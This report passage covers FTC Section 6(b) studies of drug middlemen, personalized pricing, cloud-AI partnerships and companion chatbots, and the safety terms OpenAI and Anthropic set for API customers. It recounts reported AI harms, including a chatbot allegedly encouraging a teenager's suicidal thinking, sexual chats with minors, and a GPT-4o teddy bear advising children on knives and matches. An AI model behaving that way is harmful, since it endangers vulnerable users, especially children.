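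Express Scripts settled in February 2026 and agreed to stop favoring the high-priced version of a drug over an identical cheaper one on its standard lists of covered drugs. It must also offer employers and insurers a standard plan in which patients pay no more than a drug's cost after rebates. The FTC estimated that this would save patients up to $7 billion over 10 years. Caremark accepted similar terms in July, and the FTC estimated savings of up to $8.5 billion over 10 years, plus up to $4.5 billion from rebates at the pharmacy counter.

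Those are the FTC's own estimates, and the actual savings will depend on what employers and insurers choose, since they can still ask for different terms. Olsen (2026), in *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*, reported that Optum reached a tentative agreement in June. In late October 2026, the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the case as pending and showed settlements only with the other two companies.

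Critics have attacked the Express Scripts settlement from opposite directions. The center-right American Action Forum's *PBM Policymaking via FTC Consent Agreement Inefficient and Irregular* objected that some of the terms were unrelated to the original allegation. The American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Settlement with Express Scripts Is a Mixed Bag* pointed to the 2024 report's findings about small pharmacies and to a bill that would make PBMs sell their pharmacy businesses.

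The settlement helps small pharmacies, which can choose to be paid what they spend on a drug plus a dispensing fee. But none of the terms in the FTC's summary prevents Express Scripts from requiring patients to use its own pharmacies, even though the settlement also resolves the investigation into that practice. The FTC therefore got only a partial remedy for one of the main problems the study had described.

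### Surveillance pricing: a fast report and a second study

The FTC published its first findings on surveillance pricing much sooner. In July 2024 it asked eight companies how businesses use personal data to charge different customers different prices. Axios' *FTC grills companies on AI boosted surveillance pricing* (2024) lists them as Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, Chase, Task Software, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. These companies supplied pricing tools or advice, so the FTC was mostly questioning retailers' suppliers. The FTC voted unanimously to conduct the study, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC to Study "Surveillance Pricing"*.

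On January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, the FTC published summaries of what staff had found so far. Staff described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history or mouse movements, and illustrated them with hypothetical examples. In one, a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. Using hypothetical examples protects the companies' confidential information, but it doesn't show how often real stores have used the tools this way.

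In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out the summaries to get another press release. He had a good point about the evidence, since staff had received only a couple of months of documents. But the Democrats were about to lose control of the agency and could not be sure their successors would publish anything.

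Ferguson returned to the subject after becoming chairman. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it now called personalized pricing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Under the proposal, a company may violate Section 5 if it uses customers' personal data to set a price without clearly disclosing this, and those customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which was conducting its own inquiry, praised the proposal and asked the FTC for a briefing.

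On October 28, the FTC (2026) announced a new 6(b) study. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists the nine recipients as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the FTC wants the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use, including how ride-share and delivery companies decide what to pay individual workers. Because these companies set prices themselves, their answers can show whether two people paid different prices for the same thing, which the 2024 study could not easily establish from the companies that supplied the tools.

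The study power also reaches airlines, which are exempt from Section 5. The Department of Transportation handles their unfair practices instead. Section 6(b) exempts only carriers subject to certain older transport and communications laws, and airlines are not among them. The FTC can therefore question Delta about its prices even though it could not sue Delta over them under Section 5.

### What the useful studies had in common

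The generic drug study is probably the clearest success. When a brand-name drug company sued a generic competitor for patent infringement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to delay approval of the generic for 30 months unless the case ended sooner. Some brand-name companies later registered more patents and used them to start another delay. The FTC studied how often this happened and how much time it added.

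FTC staff could answer the study's questions using patent listings, court records and approval dates. They found eight drugs with delays that ran 4 to 40 months beyond the first 30 months. The FTC recommended allowing only one delay per generic application and asked Congress to require drug companies to file certain patent settlements with the agency. The FDA limited the delays by regulation in June 2003, and Congress enacted both recommendations that December. The FTC had to go through the White House approval process first because it sent orders to nearly 80 companies, but it still finished sooner than it did in most of the later studies.

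The data broker and patent studies also had good data, but the FTC could not carry out their recommendations itself because those required new laws on subjects where Congress had no agreement. The social media study had the same problem, and it also used older data and covered much broader questions. Good evidence rarely produces a majority in a legislature, though it can help when legislators are ready to act.

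The FTC has had more success when it could use the results itself. After losing several challenges to hospital mergers, it studied completed mergers. The Disruptive Competition Project credits that work with identifying the theories of harm behind a series of successful cases, beginning with the challenge to Evanston Northwestern Healthcare's acquisition of Highland Park Hospital. The Project gives too much credit to a 1977 FTC report for the repeal of state laws that stopped pharmacists from substituting generic drugs for brand-name ones. States had begun repealing those laws earlier in the decade, though many later adopted model rules that the FTC had helped write.

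In reports in 1999, 2003 and 2008, the FTC examined whether alcohol companies were keeping their promise not to aim advertising at people under 21. The Center for American Progress similarly wants to know whether AI developers enforce the safety rules they have written for themselves.

In 2003 the alcohol industry raised the minimum share of adults over 21 in an advertisement's expected audience from 50 to 70 percent. FTC staff could check compliance against audience figures, and in 2008 they reported that about 92 percent of the placements they examined had met the standard. The companies also agreed to audit past placements and let outsiders review complaints. These changes did not require legislation, but the FTC had to return to the industry for almost a decade and needed a rule specific enough to measure.

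## What has the FTC already asked AI companies under Section 6(b)?

The FTC has ordered two 6(b) studies of AI developers. The first, in January 2024, was about deals between cloud computing companies and the developers they finance. The second, in September 2025, was about chatbots that act as companions. For that study, the FTC asked seven companies in detail how they test and monitor their chatbots and protect children. The FTC has already used Section 6(b) to ask about AI safety, then, but it has asked very little about the conditions developers set for API customers.

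### The cloud partnerships study

Developers need a lot of computing power to train and run large models, and they rent much of it from cloud companies. By 2023 the largest cloud companies were also investing billions of dollars in the developers. The FTC chose three of these partnerships to study: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment in the three at more than $20 billion, over half of it from Microsoft.

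The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to the five companies. Staff limited the orders to five subjects because the industry was changing quickly. These included the agreements themselves, the cloud companies' influence over the developers, and competition for chips and other resources. The companies were still supplying information in September 2024, long after the 45-day deadline, but the FTC published its staff report on January 17, 2025, slightly less than a year after the orders.

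The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what staff called "circular spending," in which a cloud company invests in a developer that promises to spend much of the money on the company's cloud services. According to press reports, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. This arrangement makes the investment less risky for the cloud company. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

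At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's promise to buy cloud services, but the internal documents suggested that the two were linked. One company listed the chance to win a large commitment to its cloud service first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. This shows what the FTC can learn from a compulsory order, because nobody outside the companies could have checked the public explanation.

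Staff also found that the cloud companies learned a lot about their partners' businesses. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's API, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. These findings matter for competition because all three cloud companies also develop AI models.

One finding about APIs was that at least one agreement effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model on its own before making it available on its partner's cloud platform. Deployers can often get the same model either from the developer or through a cloud company. DoorDash, for example, used Amazon's Bedrock to get the models for its voice assistant. The cloud company may therefore have its own contract with the deployer, so a study that looked only at developers' contracts could miss some of the safety requirements.

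The report mentions Snap's My AI as a product built on OpenAI's API. It notes that a developer's policies and business agreements may govern what happens to the data a deployer sends. But the FTC had not asked what those policies required of deployers, so the report does not discuss the policies further.

### What the public couldn't see

Staff blacked out parts of the report to protect confidential information, sometimes in the middle of a quotation. They usually attributed internal documents to "one" cloud company or "one respondent."

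FTC staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. That could mean one, two or all three, so readers can't tell whether the term is common.

Some of the gaps came from what the FTC asked rather than from confidentiality. Staff found that some developers got much larger discounts on computing than the cloud companies advertised. But other big customers also negotiate private discounts, and the FTC had not asked about those, so staff could not tell whether the developers were getting special treatment. A study of safety requirements could have the same problem if it collected a developer's contract with one customer and nothing to compare it with.

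The report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Staff also warned that their findings might not apply to other partnerships between cloud companies and developers.

### A 5–0 vote with two partial dissents

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report. According to the FTC, Chair Lina Khan said it showed that such partnerships can make it hard for a developer to leave its cloud company, cut start-ups off from resources they need, and expose confidential business information. Her claim was stronger than the report, which presented these effects as possibilities and called them "areas to watch."

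Republican commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak wrote separately, each agreeing with part of the report and joining the other's statement. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the FTC had learned something useful about the partnerships but dissented from the chapter on areas to watch. This was a reasonable place to divide the report, since that chapter moved from describing the contracts to discussing what might happen.

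Holyoak also suggested a future inquiry into whether agreements between cloud companies and AI developers contained terms or design requirements meant to restrict free speech in consumer products. She pointed out that some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI.

This is close to the Center for American Progress's proposal, but the concern is the opposite. The Center suspected that developers required too little of the businesses using their models, while Holyoak suspected that business contracts might require too much. If a contract required a business to filter certain answers, the Center might call that a safeguard and Holyoak censorship. The FTC would need the same contracts to investigate either concern.

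The report came out three days before the change of administration, and it was unclear what the FTC would do with it. Seven months later, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

### Why the FTC turned to chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC announced orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The commissioners again voted 3–0, but this time all three were Republicans.

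*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking. Meador also cites reports that chatbots from several companies engaged in sexual conversations with minors, and that Meta's internal guidance had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

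Meador quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the fact that technologists often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Holyoak cited the same plan's goal of faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. Both commissioners evidently thought that an administration opposed to burdensome AI regulation could still question AI companies about safety.

Holyoak was more specific about what she wanted to learn, including which age groups used companion chatbots and for how long, how common sexual conversations with minors were, and whether companies treated younger users' data differently.

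In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to use information from such studies for law enforcement, so DLA Piper was too reassuring when it told its clients that the FTC does not do this. Meador described the study as having no specific law enforcement purpose, but he also said that the Commission "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations showed that a company had broken the law.

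### What the chatbot order asks

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) has 23 numbered questions, many with a dozen or more parts. Most of them cover the period since January 2022, which includes the whole public history of ChatGPT. These are the main questions about safety and users:

| Subject | What each company must provide |
|---|---|
| Use | Monthly numbers of users, and the number and length of their chat sessions, by age group |
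| Testing before release | The harms it looked for, the measures and thresholds it applied, and the job title of whoever approved each version |
| Monitoring after release | How it detects harm, for example with automated classifiers, human reviewers or complaints |
| Safeguards | The measures it considered or tested before and after release, and its reasons for rejecting any of them |
| Company rules | The rules themselves, how it enforces them, and what it did about each violation |
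| Age limits | How it checks or estimates age, which methods it rejected, and what it does when a user appears to be a minor |
| Complaints | Monthly totals by topic and age group, with the complaints themselves in a form that hides the users' identities |

The age groups include children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17, young adults from 18 to 24, and everyone older. For chat sessions, the FTC asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. This was sensible because an average could hide a small group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

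The questions about rejected safeguards may be the most revealing. A company's public safety page describes the protections it adopted, but this order also requires the company to tell the FTC which protections it tested and dropped, and why. If a company rejected a time limit for teenagers because it would reduce their use of the chatbot, FTC staff could learn that from its answers.

They could also compare the decision with the company's finances. The order requires the company to report its monthly revenue from each chatbot, its plans to get people to chat more often or for longer, and any link it has drawn between engagement and income. The company must also hand over documents about concerns raised by employees and contractors, which should show whether the press reports of internal warnings were right.

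The FTC's announcement was mostly about children, but the order defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's answers, use or design. That definition has no age limit, so it could cover an adult who became dependent on a chatbot or lost money because of its advice. Senators later urged the FTC to look at a wider range of harms, which the order already largely allowed.

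Some of the questions are probably too broad to answer as written. In one, the FTC asks each company to account for every user message that broke a rule, including the date, the user's age group and any penalty, with no limit on how far back to go. For ChatGPT that could mean millions of messages. In the order, the FTC encourages companies to discuss narrower versions with its staff, and a representative sample would probably be just as informative.

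### No report by December 2026

The FTC had not published any results by early December 2026, almost 15 months after it announced the orders. Its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), presented to the Senate Commerce Committee in April, listed the seven companies and explained what the agency was trying to learn, but reported no findings.

In June, Ferguson spoke about a "forthcoming" report, according to MLex's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. He thought it could give lawmakers better evidence than the anecdotes and high-profile incidents that had dominated the debate. He also told MLex that the study would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy for chatbots, but signaled that the agency would be cautious at first. The October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas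 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and were not part of this study.

The chatbot study has unsurprisingly taken longer than the partnerships study already, since it has more recipients and far more questions. But several states were writing chatbot laws in the meantime. California's legislature passed one on the day the FTC announced its study, so lawmakers there had to decide without the FTC's evidence.

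Even without results, the study shows that Section 6(b) covers AI safety practices and that a Republican-led FTC will ask about them, which answers one objection to the Center for American Progress's proposal. It is less certain that the same commissioners would vote to study API contracts. Protecting children has support in both parties, but the commissioners might see a study of business contracts as more like regulation of the industry.

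### Does the order reach API customers?

The order asks OpenAI about companion products that it has "owned, operated, controlled, deployed, or offered" in the United States. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, because the order's definition includes programs that simulate human communication while giving advice or entertainment. Snap's My AI does not fit well, because OpenAI supplied a model for it but Snap offered the product.

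The questions about company rules have a similar limit. The order defines "rules" as terms, policies and procedures that apply to users, and it defines a user as a person who visits a chatbot through an app or a web browser. Snap, as a customer of OpenAI's API, is not a user. If OpenAI had one usage policy for everybody, it would have to give the FTC a copy, but it wouldn't have to explain how it checked whether API customers followed the policy or how many of them it had cut off. The same is true of Alphabet and the businesses that use Google's models.

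One of the questions about money requires each company to describe all the ways it earns income, including licensing, and to provide documents "sufficient to show" them. The order lists licensing agreements as an example of such documents. The FTC could argue that this covers OpenAI's API contracts, since OpenAI earns money by selling access to its models. But OpenAI could probably satisfy the request with a standard contract and a summary of its revenue, and the question is not about safety.

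The FTC is likely to learn more from Snap, which should have to produce its agreement with OpenAI. Every recipient must identify the model behind each of its chatbots, name any other company that developed it, explain what part outside companies play in generating the answers, and hand over the "relevant licensing or other agreements" with those companies.

That agreement could show whether a large customer accepts safety requirements that are missing from the developer's published terms, which the Center for American Progress had no way to find out. Snap also has to describe My AI's filters and system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model). If OpenAI's contract required a content filter that Snap never turned on, FTC staff could discover this by comparing the contract with the description of the filters, both of which would be in Snap's response.

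However, this evidence would cover only one deployer. Most of the other recipients are known for chatbots that run on their own models or, in Instagram's case, on those of its parent company, Meta. Snap's contract can't show what OpenAI requires of a small start-up with less bargaining power. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft received no orders in this study, so the FTC won't learn what they require unless a recipient uses their models.

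The public might not learn anything about Snap's contract either. The FTC says in the order that it will report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form, and it can't aggregate a single contract. The contract may be mainly useful to FTC staff, who could use it to write better questions for a study of developers and deployers.

The chatbot order does not ask OpenAI or Google how they find out what their API customers are doing, and that information could also matter for enforcement. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce large numbers of customer reviews without regard to their accuracy. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive consumers. In its April 2026 testimony, the FTC said it had previously used this theory only when a supplier knew, or had reason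 to know, that its customer would break the law. By that standard, a case against a developer over a deployer's deception could depend on what the developer knew about the deployer.

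## What safety requirements do developers set for API customers, and what stays hidden?

In 2024, most AI developers told API customers to follow a usage policy and recommended some safety tools, but required little else. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had stricter rules, especially for models that could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They still leave most decisions about filters and user complaints to the customer. The public can't see how often the two companies check on customers or which customers have negotiated exceptions.

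### What the Center for American Progress found

In February 2024, the Center for American Progress found usage policies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but very little about how the companies enforced them. Anthropic's policy was barely a page long. OpenAI wrote that it used automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find violations, but that statement was about GPTs, the customized chatbots people can publish in ChatGPT's store, and not about API customers.

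Enforcement looked weak even in the store. OpenAI had banned GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, yet hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared within two days of the store's opening. Two days is a short time to judge enforcement, though OpenAI could have avoided the problem by checking the bots before listing them.

Microsoft was the main exception. It sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and required customers to take some measures against misuse, without making clear how. Azure also came with a mandatory content filter.

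The Center for American Progress added Amazon to its follow-up six months later. All six developers offered filters or similar tools, and at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered them free, but deployers could leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed customers before letting them use what it called modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft asked applicants about their size and industry, and would consider only seven narrow uses.

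The Center described this as permission to weaken or turn off safety features. Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes something narrower. Microsoft employees may read prompts and answers that its systems have flagged, but they don't do so for customers approved for modified monitoring. The approval therefore affects what Microsoft can learn about a deployer's users, but not whether those users see harmful answers.

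End users had few ways to complain to a developer. Microsoft and OpenAI had feedback forms on their websites, but someone using another company's app would have had to know which developer's site to search. Google's app store required a reporting feature in Android apps that used generative AI, though not necessarily in the web versions of those apps. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI nor the app store required deployers to forward the complaints they received.

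Customer contracts sometimes went further than the public policies. Anthropic's March 2024 contract for customers using its models through Google's cloud required them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including checks on their identity and how they were using the models (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic could use this term to investigate a deployer, but the contract doesn't show whether it ever did.

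OpenAI used to check its customers much more closely. Until October 2022, it required businesses to submit their applications for review and wait for approval, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It dropped the wait that month. In November, the month it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring businesses to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. OpenAI was evidently able to check products before launch when it had far fewer customers, but doing so now would take much more work.

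### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

The Center had also complained that developers scattered their safety information across dozens of documents, which is still a problem. A company that wanted to put an OpenAI model into a toy would have to read OpenAI's usage policies, *Under 18 API Guidance*, *Safety best practices*, *Safety checks* and *Service terms* (2026), as well as its own contract. Anthropic puts more of its rules in one place, its *Usage Policy*, but has separate pages on products for minors and on its most capable models.

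| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Include weapons, fraud, cyberattacks, sexual exploitation of children, political campaigning and real-money gambling | Include weapons, fraud, cyberattacks, sexual exploitation of children, election disinformation and sexually explicit content |
| High-risk uses | A human must review automated high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and employment; tailored advice that requires a license must involve a licensed professional | A qualified person must review high-risk advice and decisions, and the deployer must tell the person affected that it used AI |
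| Telling users they are talking to an AI | No general rule, but bans on deceit and impersonation | Required for all consumer-facing chatbots |
| Identity checks | Business or identity verification for some models and features | Eligibility checks for programs that loosen safeguards |
| Filters | OpenAI runs its own checks on some requests and recommends that deployers add a filter | Anthropic runs its own real-time safeguards and recommends filters in products for minors |
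| Data retention | Up to 30 days by default; approved customers can opt out | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with temporary exceptions |
| Products for minors | "Reasonable steps" to keep content safe and age-appropriate; OpenAI may audit | Additional safeguards; Anthropic promises periodic audits |
| Dangerous capabilities | Separate approval for specialist cybersecurity models | Mythos models only for approved partners |
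| Penalties | Warnings, blocked users, and suspension or loss of access | Warnings, slower or limited access, suspension and termination |

Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses are more detailed. If a clinic uses Claude to interpret a patient's test results, a qualified person must review the interpretation, and be able to change it, before the patient receives it. The clinic must also tell the patient that it used AI. It can use Claude to explain how a disease works without review, because that is general information. Where the law permits, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim without review, but it cannot let Claude reject one without review.

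In August 2025, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements covered only outputs that reached consumers, not dealings between businesses. The current rules also cover decisions about individuals who aren't the deployer's customers, such as job applicants and employees. They require a deployer that lets Claude control a robot near people to have a qualified person who can stop it at any time, and to enforce limits on speed or force separately from the model.

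OpenAI's rule consists of one line and a list of areas. It does not say who is qualified to review a decision or what the reviewer must do, so a deployer could perhaps comply by having an employee approve hundreds of decisions an hour. Anthropic requires a "meaningful" review, which is harder to satisfy with such rapid approvals but also harder for an outsider to check.

#### Does a chatbot have to admit that it's a chatbot?

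In 2024, the Center for American Progress attributed a disclosure rule to all the major developers, quoting wording that matched an early Anthropic policy. Anthropic still has the rule and now requires deployers to make the disclosure at the start of each chat or somewhere in the product's interface.

OpenAI's November 2026 policies contain no such general rule, though they do require customers who generate speech with the Prompt-to-Voice tool to disclose that it is AI-generated. A customer-service chatbot that claimed to be human would probably violate OpenAI's ban on deceit, but one that never said whether it was human might not. Some state laws would still require it to disclose that it is AI.

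### Products for children

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its own consumer services. Since 2024, though, it has let other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, because it saw benefits in uses such as tutoring and test preparation. Minors are therefore allowed to use Claude only through other companies' products, which makes those companies' safeguards especially important.

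It isn't clear how many of those safeguards are mandatory. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes them as safeguards that the company "requires." In the guidelines themselves, Anthropic writes that companies "should" have measures such as age verification, content filters and monitoring, and later calls these measures "recommendations." If a company's users often break the rules, Anthropic may ask it to adopt the measures, and the company risks losing its account if it refuses or if the violations continue. A company with few detected violations could apparently skip most of the list, though it would still have to tell children that they were talking to an AI.

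OpenAI's guidance lists similar measures as examples of reasonable steps. It also recommends that companies use its latest flagship models for children, because those have the newest protections. That is sensible but could be expensive for a toy company, which has to pay for every conversation after selling the toy once.

OpenAI prohibits deployers from processing the personal data of children under 13 through the API until they have set up zero data retention, which means that OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts and answers. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, prohibited customers from sending such data at all. The new rule protects children's privacy, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to investigate a chatbot that says something dangerous to a young child. OpenAI can still run automated checks during the conversation, but it generally can't go back and read what the chatbot said.

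### Who keeps the conversations?

Privacy and safety also conflict for adults. A developer can use software to check each request as it arrives, but some misuse is only visible across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask a series of questions that each look harmless. The developer or its software needs access to the earlier questions to find the pattern.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, including some prompts and answers. It lets approved customers exclude their content from the logs and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This is reasonable for a hospital with confidential records and a good compliance department. But if the customer itself breaks the rules, OpenAI lacks some of the evidence it would need to find out.

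Anthropic adopted a stricter policy in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from these models and their successors for at least 30 days, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, blocked requests to Fable 5 on its Bedrock service unless the customer had explicitly allowed data sharing with Anthropic. Deployers can't miss a requirement enforced this way, because their product stops working, but they could overlook one stated only in a usage policy.

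Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention, and introduced a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff can see the type and severity of any misuse the software finds, but they can't read the conversation.

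This gives OpenAI a way to detect misuse without holding a hospital's or bank's confidential records. It works less well when OpenAI suspects the deployer itself, because the deployer can decide whether to share the underlying conversations. OpenAI can still withdraw zero retention from a particular customer and have people review the flagged content if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first notify the customer in writing, which could warn a dishonest customer.

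The two companies' policies may be converging. Anthropic has announced its own system for keeping monitoring data in a customer's cloud, which it plans to introduce in phases from fall 2026. In the meantime, it is letting some customers use the Fable models without data retention for internal business applications.

### The strictest rules are for the most dangerous models

OpenAI began to require more identification in 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that organizations would need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use certain future models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, one on a business and one on a person's identity. For the business check, OpenAI asks for details such as the organization's legal name and address.

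Specialist cybersecurity models have much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer needs approval for a particular project and model, and separate approval for the more specialized level of access. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its highest cybersecurity risk category, a customer must also list the network addresses it will send requests from. In ChatGPT workspaces that an organization manages, an approved company can't extend its access to customers or other third parties, according to an OpenAI help page.

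OpenAI also monitors its general models for use in dangerous biology and chemistry. Since GPT-5, it has used classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. If a deployer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the deployer's access to the model.

OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that deployers send it a code that identifies each end user without revealing the person's name. If one user asks suspicious questions, OpenAI can then block that person instead of the deployer's whole service, so most deployers with many users have a good reason to send the codes.

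OpenAI writes that it can't currently unblock an individual code, so a block on an innocent user could be hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells people whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support.

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved partners. It also has verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences that let customers apply for looser safeguards on its other models.

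These measures are much stronger than the ones the Center for American Progress found in 2024, but they were designed for dangers such as viruses or hacking, where developers can often recognize a request from the text alone. Developers would have more trouble recognizing that a lonely teenager has become dependent on a companion chatbot, or that a chatbot's maker has advertised it as a therapist.

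### Which of the 2024 criticisms still hold?

The criticism that safety filters are optional is still largely right. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that checks text for harmful content, but deployers can use their own filter or none. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that deployers test their products against hostile users. It recommends that people review answers before anyone relies on them, and its usage policies require human review in some cases.

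OpenAI gives deployers a financial reason to leave safety features on. It promises to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature. That may matter to a publisher, but the promise covers only intellectual property, so it doesn't help a child who gets a dangerous answer.

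End users also remain in a weak position. OpenAI recommends that deployers give users an easy way to report problems and have a human monitor the reports, but it doesn't tell deployers to forward them to OpenAI. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email, including from people who use Claude through another company. But it tells deployers that they don't have to reveal which model they use, so someone with a complaint about a Claude-based chatbot may never learn that they can write to Anthropic.

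The developers have improved most on enforcement. They now explain some of their monitoring and penalties, and OpenAI gives the usual number of days between a warning and a cutoff. The Center's phrase "almost nonexistent" would be wrong for either company's rules in late 2026, though it would be closer to the truth for two of the four priorities in the Center's follow-up, filters that are on by default and a direct route for complaints.

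Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API, by contrast, prohibited customers from using it in products aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, so a toy company couldn't legitimately have used it for a talking doll. Meta can ban a use in the license for its downloadable Llama models, but when a deployer runs a model on its own computers, Meta has no logs to inspect and no access to cut off.

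### A chatbot and a teddy bear

Two cases show how differently the authorities and a developer can respond when a deployer's product appears unsafe for children.

In January 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over My AI's alleged risks and harms to young users. The FTC said it had reason to believe Snap was breaking the law or was about to. It doesn't normally announce such referrals, and it didn't publish the complaint, so the public couldn't see what My AI had allegedly done or whether the problem came from OpenAI's model or from Snap's changes to it.

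The three Democratic commissioners approved the referral with both Republicans absent. Ferguson, one of the absent Republicans, wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and identified no tangible harm. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later, so the agency was unlikely to press the Justice Department to sue. But he was still open to questions about My AI, since the FTC under him included Snap in its chatbot study that September.

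The second case involved Kumma, FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys in which Kumma told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI then said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

FoloToy took its products off the market and announced a safety review, but it began selling the bear again before the end of the month. The press soon reported that the toy was running on newer OpenAI models. OpenAI may have had good reasons to restore the company's access, such as better filters or a safer model, but a parent buying the bear could not have known what had changed.

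OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public, and it could do so because FoloToy depended on its API. The case is less reassuring about detection, because a consumer group discovered the problem by buying the toy and talking to it, which OpenAI could have done itself. OpenAI may have already noticed the violations or warned FoloToy, and its internal records would show whether it had.

### What the public can't check

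The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. In its 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release and what effects the models had, the information that would show whether safety requirements work.

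The published terms don't show how many deployers the developers check. Anthropic promises to audit deployers that serve minors "periodically," which could mean every month or every few years. OpenAI only reserves the right to do so. Neither explains what an audit involves. An employee might use the product for an afternoon or only read a form that the deployer filled in.

It is also difficult to tell how often deployers break the rules. Gülen reported that when OpenAI introduced its ID checks in 2025, it blamed a "small minority" of API customers who deliberately violated its policies, but that could mean dozens of companies or thousands.

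Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts, but it covers more than API customers. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026; Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase might reflect more abuse, better detection or more users. The totals also combine people who violated the consumer terms, businesses that violated the commercial terms, and accounts from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. A banned business with a million users might count as one account, the same as a new spammer.

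Exceptions for particular customers are the hardest to see. OpenAI says it can exempt "specific partners" from some of its usage policies after reviewing the proposed use and the safeguards, and may put the conditions in a written agreement. When OpenAI tightened the policies, its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) said that permissions in existing agreements would continue. An outsider who reads the new policies therefore can't be sure that they apply in full to any given customer.

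Anthropic may also change its restrictions for government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Its public *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of allowing selected agencies to analyze foreign intelligence. This doesn't show that businesses get similar exceptions, but a large customer has more bargaining power than a start-up that accepts the standard terms, and any exceptions it negotiated would be in a private contract.

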